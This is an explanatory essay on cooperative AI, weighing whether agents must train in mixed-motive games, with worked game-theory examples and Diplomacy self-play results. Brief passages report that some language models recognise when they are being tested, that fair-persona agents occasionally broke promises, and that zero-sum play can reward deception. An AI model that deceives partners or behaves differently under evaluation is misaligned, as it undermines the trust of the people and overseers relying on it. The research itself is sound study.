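# Does learning to cooperate require training in mixed-motive games?

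## The claim and the terms it uses

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people they act for, can find outcomes that leave all of them better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out an agenda for the field and argues roughly as follows. Many of the best-known game-playing programs learned on games such as chess and Go, where one side's win is the other side's loss. Such games can't reward the two sides for working together, so a program that trains on them has no chance to learn how. AI systems will have to cooperate with people and with each other, so researchers should spend more of their effort on games in which the players have something to gain together.

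Whether this is right depends on how strongly one reads the argument and on the kind of AI system. In 2020, researchers typically studied a program that learned one game from scratch. Today they usually study a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of human writing before it plays any game.

### Rewards and partners

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time.

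*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) classifies games by how the agents' rewards relate. In a common-interest game, every agent receives the same reward, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two agents, whatever one gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists also use a broader term, general-sum, for any game whose payoffs need not add up to a constant, so that agents can gain or lose together.

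In a game with three players, two of them can usually gain by combining against the third, even if only one player can win. "Zero-sum" will therefore mean two-player zero-sum unless stated otherwise. Such games are a small fraction of all games. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. There are 144 distinct games of this sort, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

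Researchers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself. They commonly aim for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff against any opponent. The designer can therefore ignore who the opponent will be. Other games lack this guarantee. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but they risk a collision if some keep left and others keep right. Each rule is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partner uses it too.

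An agent trained only with itself may settle on a convention that no other agent shares and still score very well in self-play. Researchers usually check for this with cross-play, in which they pair the agent with partners from separate training runs. Zero-shot coordination means that the agents work well together when they first meet, without further training. Mixed-motive games add another difficulty because unfamiliar partners may have different goals. Du and colleagues say that an agent in these games must reciprocate with like-minded partners while resisting those who would exploit it, and that to do both it must have encountered sufficiently diverse behaviour in training.

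### The argument of 2020

Dafoe and colleagues credited work on zero-sum games with tremendous progress in chess, Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II, and said such games were attractive because they are mathematically tractable. But two-player zero-sum games, they wrote, "provide no opportunity for the agents to learn how to cooperate". They welcomed the field's shift towards common-interest games, and added that mixed-motive settings would be critical because some strategic dynamics, such as trust and commitment problems, arise only there.

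They also tried to measure how lopsided the research was. Using keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", they sorted papers on multi-agent problems into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, and then looked at which papers different fields cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keyword method a rough proxy. Taken at face value, it shows a tilt towards conflict in machine learning, though some 85% or more of the field's multi-agent citations still went to other papers. The count also measures what researchers read, so it cannot show what agents learn.

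What would an agent have to learn? Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities.

Understanding is the ability to take into account what others will do and the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. For example, a driver who sees a pedestrian walking along looking at a phone has to judge whether the pedestrian knows the car is there.

Communication means sharing information, including one's intentions. Two friends who want to meet do better to compare calendars than to guess separately when the other is free. Communicating is fairly easy when both sides want the same thing, but when their interests conflict, each has reason to mislead the other and knows that the other does too.

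Commitment means credibly binding one's later action. For example, a driver waiting for a parking space may be blocking the cars behind, but would let them past if their drivers could convincingly promise not to take the space. The textbook example of a commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues use, both score 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, but a lone defector scores 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The game is therefore a social dilemma, which is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Neither player lacks information, so better understanding does not help. Talk alone does not help either, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates does.

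Institutions are the rules and expectations that structure a group's behaviour, from the side of the road people drive on to courts and constitutions. They include norms, which are shared rules of conduct backed by approval, sanction or expectation, as when users of a file-sharing network refuse files to people who never share their own. An institution belongs to a group, but a single agent can learn to recognise norms, follow them and help enforce them, so this capability usually appears as norm-following in experiments on agents.

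Together these skills make up cooperative competence, the ability to find and sustain joint gains with others.

### Three claims in one

People who invoke the 2020 argument can mean at least three different things by it:

- Claim A: training on zero-sum games cannot teach cooperation.
- Claim B: of all the games an agent might train on, only mixed-motive ones can teach certain cooperative skills.
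- Claim C: AI systems must therefore train on mixed-motive games if they are to cooperate well.

Claim A is closest to the text, but the text makes a narrower claim than the slogan, since it concerns only two players with nothing to gain together. Dafoe and colleagues note that games between two teams contain pure common interest within each team, and they suggest that strong competition between groups may be a valuable way to learn cooperative skills. Even a game that offers no opportunity to cooperate can teach something that later proves useful for cooperating, such as reading an opponent's intentions. Dafoe and colleagues also mention counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm from poker research that others later used to improve results in mixed-motive games. Researchers carried that method over, so the example does not show that a poker-playing agent carried over a skill.

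Claim B goes further than anything they wrote. They say that trust and commitment *problems* arise only where motives are mixed. An agent might still learn to solve those problems elsewhere, just as pilots learn in classrooms and simulators how to ditch an aircraft in water. To get from their sentence to claim B, one must add that agents acquire a skill only from tasks that reward it. This is fairly plausible for an agent that starts from random behaviour, because its policy changes only in response to reward, and a game in which nobody can usefully promise anything will not reward keeping promises. It is much less plausible for a system that already knows a lot when it starts the game. Claim B also cannot cover all four capabilities. Friends comparing calendars have a common interest, and agents could learn that kind of communication in a common-interest game. That leaves mixed-motive games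 for the skills that involve temptation, such as deciding whom to trust, how to bind oneself and when to punish.

Claim C needs the further premise that no other source supplies the skills. Claims A and B compare games only with other games, but language models learn mostly from other material. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of human text; in post-training, developers train it further to shape its behaviour. Human text contains many examples of haggling, treaties, broken promises and apologies, as well as explanations of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a model can learn cooperative skills from this text, claim C is false even if claims A and B are true.

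A defender of claim C might answer that human text is second-hand mixed-motive experience. This answer has some merit, but it makes the claim trivial, since every language model would then have had the required training before playing any game. It also obscures the difference between reading about a negotiation and having a stake in one. During pretraining, the model is scored on how well it predicts the next word of a negotiation, regardless of which party got the better deal or whether the deal collapsed. Experiments are needed to determine whether having a stake matters or whether reading about other people's stakes is enough.

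In their 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues recommended that research shift towards games that permit cooperation, including common-interest games, and called for training environments where cooperative capabilities are crucial to success. They did not make the stronger claim that cooperation can be learned *only* in mixed-motive games, and one can accept their advice as sensible without believing that claim.

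A year later, Dafoe and five co-authors came nearer to the missing premise in *Cooperative AI* (2021), a comment in *Nature* that called on scientists to reconceive AI as deeply social. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the group believed that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI. This is still weaker than saying it could not emerge that way, but it is a prediction that can be checked now that language models exist.

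### Able to cooperate, inclined to cooperate

The word "cooperative" in this claim can describe either a disposition or a skill. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the host suggested to Dafoe that today's chatbots already seem very nice. Dafoe agreed but said this was beside the point, because cooperative skill "is distinct from a cooperative disposition". A person who sends an AI system to bargain for them wants a faithful delegate that can still find the deal that suits both parties, rather than one that is nice to the other side.

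Competence is the ability to find and sustain joint gains, and disposition is the tendency to use that ability. An agent can have the competence without the disposition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, makes the same distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Dafoe helped to found the organisation, which funds much of the work in this area. The call also warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism, because an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit and few people would want to deploy it.

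An agent's disposition can considerably change what happens in a game. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people took part in social dilemmas that allowed communication, with language-model agents that had a selfish, cooperative or fair persona. People cooperated less with the selfish and cooperative agents than with other people. They cooperated as much with the fair agents as with other people, even though the fair agents occasionally broke promises they had made before the game.

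An agent that defects in a social dilemma may be unable to see or secure the joint gain, or it may see the gain but prefer the larger payoff from defecting. A cooperation rate does not distinguish between these cases, which complicates almost every result in the area. Training that raises the rate is similarly ambiguous, because it may change an agent's skills or its preferences. Hammond and colleagues list experiments in which agents cooperated more after researchers made them averse to inequality or made them care more about future rewards. These interventions changed the agents' preferences, but the increase in cooperation does not show that the agents became more skilled at achieving what they wanted.

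### What the argument became

By 2025 Dafoe was making a different case for the field, telling 80,000 Hours that cooperative skill is useful for so many purposes that almost any programme of AI development should produce some of it as a by-product. The case for early investment now rests on a bet that it will make powerful systems more cooperatively skilled than they would otherwise be. This position concedes much of the premise that claim C needs, though it does not strictly contradict the *Nature* comment, because "some" skill may fall well short of cooperative intelligence. Dafoe also described the strongest version of the by-product view, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", on which cooperative competence grows with general ability until AI systems can solve the world's coordination problems by themselves. Dafoe had doubts about this hypothesis, partly because AI systems may have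 stranger goals than humans and be harder for one another to read, and considered it an open question how cooperatively skilled present systems are.

Hammond and colleagues, who include Hughes, Leibo and Larson from the 2020 paper, give different forecasts for different games. They think it reasonable to expect that coordination failures between agents with a shared goal will ease as general abilities improve, even if these failures remain a risk in the near term. They are less hopeful when goals differ, because more capable agents may pursue their own side's advantage more effectively and leave everyone worse off. On this view, mixed-motive settings remain the hard case largely because of their incentives, and only partly because agents lack skill.

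Researchers are also less confident in simple games as tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, written after a 2025 research retreat, gives several reasons why running the Prisoner's Dilemma again with a language model proves little. The classic games are probably in the training data. Behaviour changes with the wording of the scenario. Some models recognise that they are being tested, and many are not strategic enough for "cooperation" to mean much. The post proposes measuring separate properties, and distinguishes how well a model reasons about norms from how much it tends to comply with them.

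In 2026 attention shifted further towards the environments in which agents interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research, jointly with the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders. The foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes agents that different actors deploy across shared digital infrastructure. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents it as a way to learn which infrastructure can support mutually beneficial outcomes. If a good contract system can make cooperation the rational choice for any agent, how the agent was trained matters somewhat less, though it must still be competent enough to use the contract.

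None of this settles whether claims A, B and C are true, and the evidence comes from particular agents in particular games. Three questions help to place each case:

- Was there a shared stake in training? That is, could the agent's reward rise together with another player's? If it could not, and the agent cooperates anyway, the skill came from somewhere else.
- Was the test partner unfamiliar? Success with a copy of oneself may be nothing more than a private convention.
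- Did the skill carry over? An agent may keep its promises in the game that rewarded it for doing so and show no sign of the habit in the next one.

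## What zero-sum games can and cannot teach, in four small games

Claim A, that training on zero-sum games cannot teach cooperation, rests on a short mathematical argument. Two-player games with two options each are enough to show it. The table gives the payoffs of four such games, with the first player's payoff listed first. The numbers for the last three come from Dafoe and colleagues.

| Game (option A, option B) | Both A | A against B | B against A | Both B |
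|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Stag Hunt (stag, hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

### Matching pennies: nothing to agree on

Two players each lay down a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if both coins show the same side, and the opponent wins if they differ. A player who favours one side is easy to beat, so it makes sense to randomise. If the matcher shows heads with probability p, the matcher's expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The worse of these is −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = ½, where it equals 0. The matcher can therefore secure an average of 0 against any opponent by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent can do the same.

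The two guarantees meet exactly, and this is no accident of the example. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem, which applies to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. If x and y are the players' strategies, randomised ones included, and u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff, then

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

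The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first player to. Both sides equal v, the value of the game. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the first player's strategy guarantees v and the second player's strategy holds the first player to at most v.

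Equilibrium strategies are therefore interchangeable. Suppose a game has two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Strategy x gets at least v against any strategy, including y′, and y′ gives up at most v against any strategy, including x. So when x meets y′, the result is exactly v, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but it has more if each player can use either a penny or a dime and the choice of coin doesn't affect who wins. A player who has only tossed pennies can then meet one who has only tossed dimes, and neither is at a disadvantage. Likewise, an agent that has reached equilibrium through self-play can face a stranger without agreeing on anything beforehand.

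If the players can talk before they play, the matcher might announce, "I will show heads." An opponent who believed this would show tails, so the matcher would do better to lie and show tails as well. Knowing this, the opponent should ignore the announcement and toss a coin. Dafoe and colleagues explain that when interests conflict completely, any message one side wants heard is one the other side does not want to hear. Lying would work for a while against a gullible opponent. An agent might therefore learn to deceive, or to disregard what others tell it, but it would have no reason to learn to communicate honestly.

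A trusted mediator would not help either. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends one to each player, so that neither gains by disobeying. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium gives the first player exactly v and the second −v.

Committing to a strategy in advance doesn't help the matcher either. If the matcher visibly commits to heads, the opponent shows tails and the matcher gets −1. If the matcher commits to showing heads with probability p, the opponent picks the more damaging reply and the matcher gets −|2p − 1| on average, the same worst case as before. The best commitment is a fair coin toss, which yields an average of 0, and the matcher could get that without committing. Conitzer shows that commitment gives no advantage in zero-sum games in general, and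 *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) uses this result to analyse a contest between two robotaxi firms.

This is the sound part of claim A. In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, and against a competent opponent, neither a message nor a promise can raise a player's reward above what the player could secure alone. Reinforcement learning therefore has no reward signal here that could teach players to communicate honestly or keep promises.

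### Stag Hunt: what a message is worth

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 1 if they hunt the stag together and 0 for hunting hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the expected payoff from hunting stag is p − 1.2(1 − p) = 2.2p − 1.2. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal should hunt hare.

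The game has two equilibria: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. If a stag hunter from the first is matched with a hare hunter from the second, they get −1.2 and 0. Each strategy works well in its own equilibrium, but together the two hunters do worse than in either one. So equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable in this game, unlike in matching pennies. Interchangeability can also fail when players share every reward, as when one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right.

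Here a believed message changes the outcome. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe a statement about what the speaker will do. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" passes the first test because, if the partner then hunts stag, the speaker earns 1 by hunting stag too and 0 by hunting hare. With the payoffs in the table, it also passes the second, at least in the sense that lying brings no benefit, because a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the partner does.

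A small change in the payoffs spoils this. In a version that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each, while a lone rabbit hunter gets 8 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. A rabbit hunter now wants the other to hunt stag, since that leaves more rabbits. Either hunter would therefore say "I will hunt stag", whatever they planned to do. Aumann concluded that talk would achieve nothing in this game, but Farrell and Rabin suspected it would still help a good deal.

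Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, studied the question with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, each with a different opponent, and in half the sessions the players first told each other what they intended to choose. When the safe option paid the same whatever the partner did, messages raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from 2% to 70%. With payoffs like Aumann's, that share rose only from 5.5% to 18.5%, and mismatches rose from 27% to 47% of outcomes. People announced much the same things in both games. But after both players had announced the better option, they chose it more than 96% of the time in the first game and less than half the time in the second.

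So Aumann was mostly right about this game, though talk had some effect. The result also makes it harder to treat communication as a single skill that an agent either has or lacks. An agent trained only on the first game would have learned to trust announcements, but people in the second game broke theirs more often than they kept them.

Talk can also convey what a speaker knows, but it gradually conveys less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In a simple case, a worker's ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The employer wants to set the difficulty of a job equal to the worker's ability, and the worker wants a job slightly harder than that, by an amount b. An exact report is not credible, because the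 worker would always exaggerate a little, but a vague report can be. If b is 0.1, the worker can credibly say whether their ability is above or below 0.3. The employer then sets the difficulty at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A worker with ability of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so workers below that point prefer to say "low" and workers above it prefer to say "high". Once b reaches 0.25, no informative report is credible.

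### Chicken: what a commitment is worth

Two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but nothing in the game determines which of the two the drivers will reach. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time. The expected payoff is then the same for swerving (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75) and going straight (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75), and the drivers crash one time in four.

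If one driver visibly locks the steering wheel, the other must choose between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, and so swerves. The committed driver gets 1.5, twice the earlier average. In matching pennies, by contrast, the player who publicly committed to a single action lost 1.

The other driver might not call this cooperation, however. The two payoffs now add up to 2 instead of 1.5, because nobody crashes, but the driver who swerves gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. Conitzer gives a more unequal example. Without commitment, both players get 1. If the first player can commit to a suitable randomised strategy, its payoff rises to as much as 2.5, while the other's drops to about 0.5. An agent that learns to commit in games like these may have learned to get its way, and Dafoe and colleagues themselves warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

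A traffic light that picks at random who goes straight raises each driver's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither driver gains by disobeying, since a driver told to swerve would crash by going straight, and a driver told to go straight would lose 0.5 by swerving. This is a correlated equilibrium, which can't raise either player's payoff in a zero-sum game.

Talking beforehand may not help the drivers coordinate. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies a related problem, in which firms consider entering a market that has room for only one. Cheap talk produced some coordination there, but could not make it complete if there was even a small amount of conflict. It helps even less in Chicken under a natural rule. If exactly one driver claims the road, that driver gets it, and otherwise both go back to randomising. When one driver claims the road, the other gets 0.5 by giving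 way but can expect 0.75 by claiming it too. Both therefore claim it every time and end up randomising, as they would have without talking.

A cleverer way to use words is for each driver to say "odd" or "even" at the same moment. If they say the same word, the first driver goes straight, and if they differ, the second does. If both choose at random, this works like the traffic light and is worth 1 to each. Farrell and Rabin describe this method for a couple who cannot agree on an evening out, but they doubt that such fair solutions will emerge and think each person is more likely to argue for the outcome they prefer.

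### The Prisoner's Dilemma: how far ahead the learner looks

In Chicken, a player can gain by committing to one action whatever the other does. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating unconditionally gets −0.5, because the other player does best by defecting and getting 1.5. A promise to cooperate only if the other player does works better, because the other player then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

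Repetition can do the work of a binding promise. Suppose the players meet again and again, and a reward t rounds away counts for δᵗ times as much as the same reward today. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. It can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be another round. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth

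1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, which means δ ≥ 1/3. Cooperating is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 1 at δ = 0, while defecting is worth 1.5 in both cases. The threshold is also 1/3 against a tit-for-tat partner, who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

Two agents trained on a Prisoner's Dilemma will still learn to defect if each counts only the reward from the current round, even though the game is mixed-motive. To learn to cooperate, an agent must count rewards over enough rounds to include its partner's retaliation or continued cooperation. Even a long match may not be enough if both players know exactly when it ends. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before,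 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation either. A discount factor δ of 1/3 or more makes cooperation possible, but permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at every δ, because cooperating with a partner who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 a round and achieves nothing. Agents that start from random behaviour can end up in this equilibrium even when a better outcome is available.

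It would help if one player could propose the better arrangement. Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which offers to cut its output if the other does the same. If both firms are patient enough, the offer is self-committing, because a firm that expects the other to restrain itself and to retaliate against cheating does best to do likewise. The offer is not self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut back. Farrell and Rabin think such talk may work anyway, and note that antitrust law discourages it. If it does work, customers pay higher prices, so a joint gain for the players can be a loss for people outside the game.

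### Where the argument runs out

Zero-sum games reward an agent for predicting what others will do. If an opponent in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who notices and always shows heads earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round on average, while one who keeps tossing a fair coin earns 0. In poker, a good player also infers from the betting what cards an opponent may hold. The incentive to predict fades as opponents approach equilibrium play, which leaves no pattern to exploit.

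A two-player zero-sum game gives an agent no practice in finding out what the other side wants, because the opponent's preferences are the agent's own with the sign reversed. In a negotiation, finding this out may be most of what an agent has to do. A seller who discovers that the buyer cares more about early delivery than about price can offer a deal that suits both. Matching pennies never rewards an agent for looking for such a deal.

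A game can be general-sum even if the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In matching pennies, doubling the matcher's payoffs means that the matcher wins or loses 2 while the opponent still wins or loses 1. The payoffs no longer add up to zero, or to any other constant, but whatever helps one player still hurts the other. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves a general version of this observation, which goes back to the 1950s. Under standard assumptions about how players value gambles, if two players' preferences are always opposed, their utilities satisfy u₂ = −αu₁ + β for some positive α, so the game is zero-sum in different units. The change of units is unlikely to matter to a learner. According to *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022), several standard learning rules, with suitable learning rates, behave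 in such games just as they would in a "hidden" zero-sum game.

Players' interests are "always opposed" only if their preferences conflict over gambles as well as definite outcomes. Suppose a game has three outcomes, with payoffs of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The players rank these in exactly opposite order, but both prefer the middle outcome, which gives each of them 2, to a coin toss between the other two, which gives each an average of 1.5. A classification based only on rankings, like the catalogue of 144 games, cannot show whether a game allows this kind of compromise.

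Adding a move can also create a joint gain. Dafoe and colleagues observe that players in some games of pure conflict gain a common interest once one can pass a benefit to the other, even at a loss. If players can transfer points in the doubled version of matching pennies, the opponent could agree to let the matcher win in return for 1.5 points. The matcher would finish with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the opponent with −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so both would do better than the 0 they can expect from playing without a deal. The original game allows no such deal because the points always add up to zero.

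Claim A therefore holds best in a narrower form, that reward cannot teach an agent to find joint gains in a game that has none. What an agent has learned before the game also matters, even for something as simple as the message in Stag Hunt. Farrell and Rabin explain that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker makes meaningless noises and the listener ignores them. They find this absurd for people, because people who share a language start from a word's usual meaning and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. Two agents that start from random behaviour have no usual meanings to rely on and can babble indefinitely. A language model has already learned the word "stag" before it plays. Experiments would be needed to show whether it has also learned when to believe a hunter who says it, and whether long training on matching pennies would erase what it had learned.

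## Diplomacy: one algorithm with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and fight over 34 supply centres. Whoever controls 18 of them wins. The game has no dice. Each turn, all the players secretly write an order for every army and fleet they own, and then the orders take effect simultaneously.

A unit can hold its position, move, ferry an army across water, or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. All units are equally strong, so an army attacking alone cannot dislodge a defender. With one supporter it can, if the defender has none. A support order must name the exact move it supports. If France orders its army in Marseille to support a German army's move from Munich to Burgundy, and Germany sends that army somewhere else, the French army's turn is wasted. Germany may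 have promised to go to Burgundy, but the rules do not enforce promises.

Much of the research uses "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. They still communicate through their orders. For example, a player may show goodwill by supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores always add up to 1, which is why researchers call Diplomacy zero-sum, but two players can still both gain by cooperating. Suppose six players hold 5 centres each and the seventh holds 4. A player with 5 centres scores 25/166, or 15%. If two of these players join forces and each take 2 centres from a third player with 5, they hold 7 each and score 49/190, or 26%, while the other five all score less than before. A player who never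 cooperates rarely does well, but since only one player can win outright, the members of every alliance eventually have a reason to break it.

Diplomacy is therefore zero-sum among all seven players but mixed-motive between any two of them, so claim A, which is about two-player games, does not cover it.

### DORA against one opponent

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games. They trained it separately on a two-player variant and on the full seven-player game, using the same map and nearly the same algorithm, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of alliances.

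DORA has two neural networks. The value network estimates each player's final score from a given position, and the proposal network suggests plausible sets of orders. On each turn of a training game, the program does the following:

1. It draws up to 50 candidate sets of orders for each player from the proposal network.
2. It uses the value network to estimate how combinations of these orders would turn out, which gives a payoff table for a game lasting one turn.
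3. It approximates an equilibrium of this small game by regret matching, a procedure that repeatedly shifts probability towards the orders that would have done better so far.
4. It usually plays orders drawn from that equilibrium and sometimes a random candidate. It then trains the value network towards the equilibrium's payoffs and the proposal network towards its probabilities.

A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so the proposal network may never generate the best one. DORA therefore also randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising candidates, and adds an altered set if it does better against the current equilibrium.

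In the two-player variant, France plays Austria, with no one else to ally with. An exact version of the algorithm provably converges to an equilibrium in such games. DORA only approximates this algorithm, but it beat top human players. Five of them, including the one ranked first in the variant, played 26 games against it after practicing as much as they wanted. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices. Another program, trained solely to exploit DORA, won about 90% of its games against it, so DORA was still some way from a true equilibrium.

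### DORA among six others

With seven players, equally good agents should average a score of 1/7, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of an agent against six copies of another. One of the opponents was SearchBot, an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. They also trained HumanDNVI-NPU, which learns by self-play much as DORA does but starts from networks trained on human games. Throughout its training, a fixed network that imitates people proposes the candidate orders.

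| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | HumanDNVI-NPU | 0.5% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% |

The rows for the two runs of DORA are the most informative. The runs used the same algorithm with different random seeds, and each agent did badly among copies of the other. A difference in skill could explain one low score but not both. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria. For instance, when two players attack a third, they must agree on which unit moves and which supports, and either choice works if both players make it. These equilibria are not interchangeable, unlike those of matching pennies.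 Agents that share every reward can fail in the same way with partners they did not train with.

DORA still scored 22.8% when it played alone among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitates people, so tactical skill can make up for some missed signals. The test is also harsh, because a lone outsider faces six players with identical habits. And a high score among copies is only indirect evidence that the copies were cooperating.

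More direct evidence from DipNet's developers is not encouraging. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet first to imitate human players and then by self-play. They counted how often one power supported another, and how often that support was effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. Among copies of the imitating agent, 10.2% of supports for other powers were effective. After self-play, the agents supported each other slightly more often, but only 5.3% of these supports were effective. For human players, the figure was 7.7% without messages and 23.6% when they could talk privately.

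DipNet's self-play used a simpler method than DORA's, with no search for an equilibrium, so the two results may have different causes. Still, Diplomacy offers many opportunities for alliance, and training on it made agents worse at helping even their own copies. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game rewards cooperation only if the learner finds a partner who reciprocates.

### Why poker escaped

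Self-play also produced Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Six-player poker lacks the guarantee that two-player zero-sum games have, so it may seem surprising that Pluribus did not fail as DORA did.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, offer an explanation. A game is polymatrix if it splits into separate two-player contests, so that player i's payoff is a sum with one term for each opponent j:

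uᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ).

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two players' strategies. Suppose each contest is also zero-sum, or at least constant-sum. A strategy that is safe in every contest is then safe against all the opponents at once, because each opponent can lower the player's payoff only in their own contest.

However, an equilibrium of the whole game may not be an equilibrium in every contest. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, two players can attack either each other or a third player, who can defend or relax. While the first two attack each other, the third can safely relax, and no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. If both attackers then attack the third player instead, that player loses twice. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a condition called subgame stability, which requires an equilibrium of the whole game to be close to an equilibrium in each contest.

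Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff when a polymatrix game stands in for the real one, and let γ be the most that anyone could gain by changing strategy in a single contest. If strangers replace the training partners in a game with n players, a strategy learned by self-play loses at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

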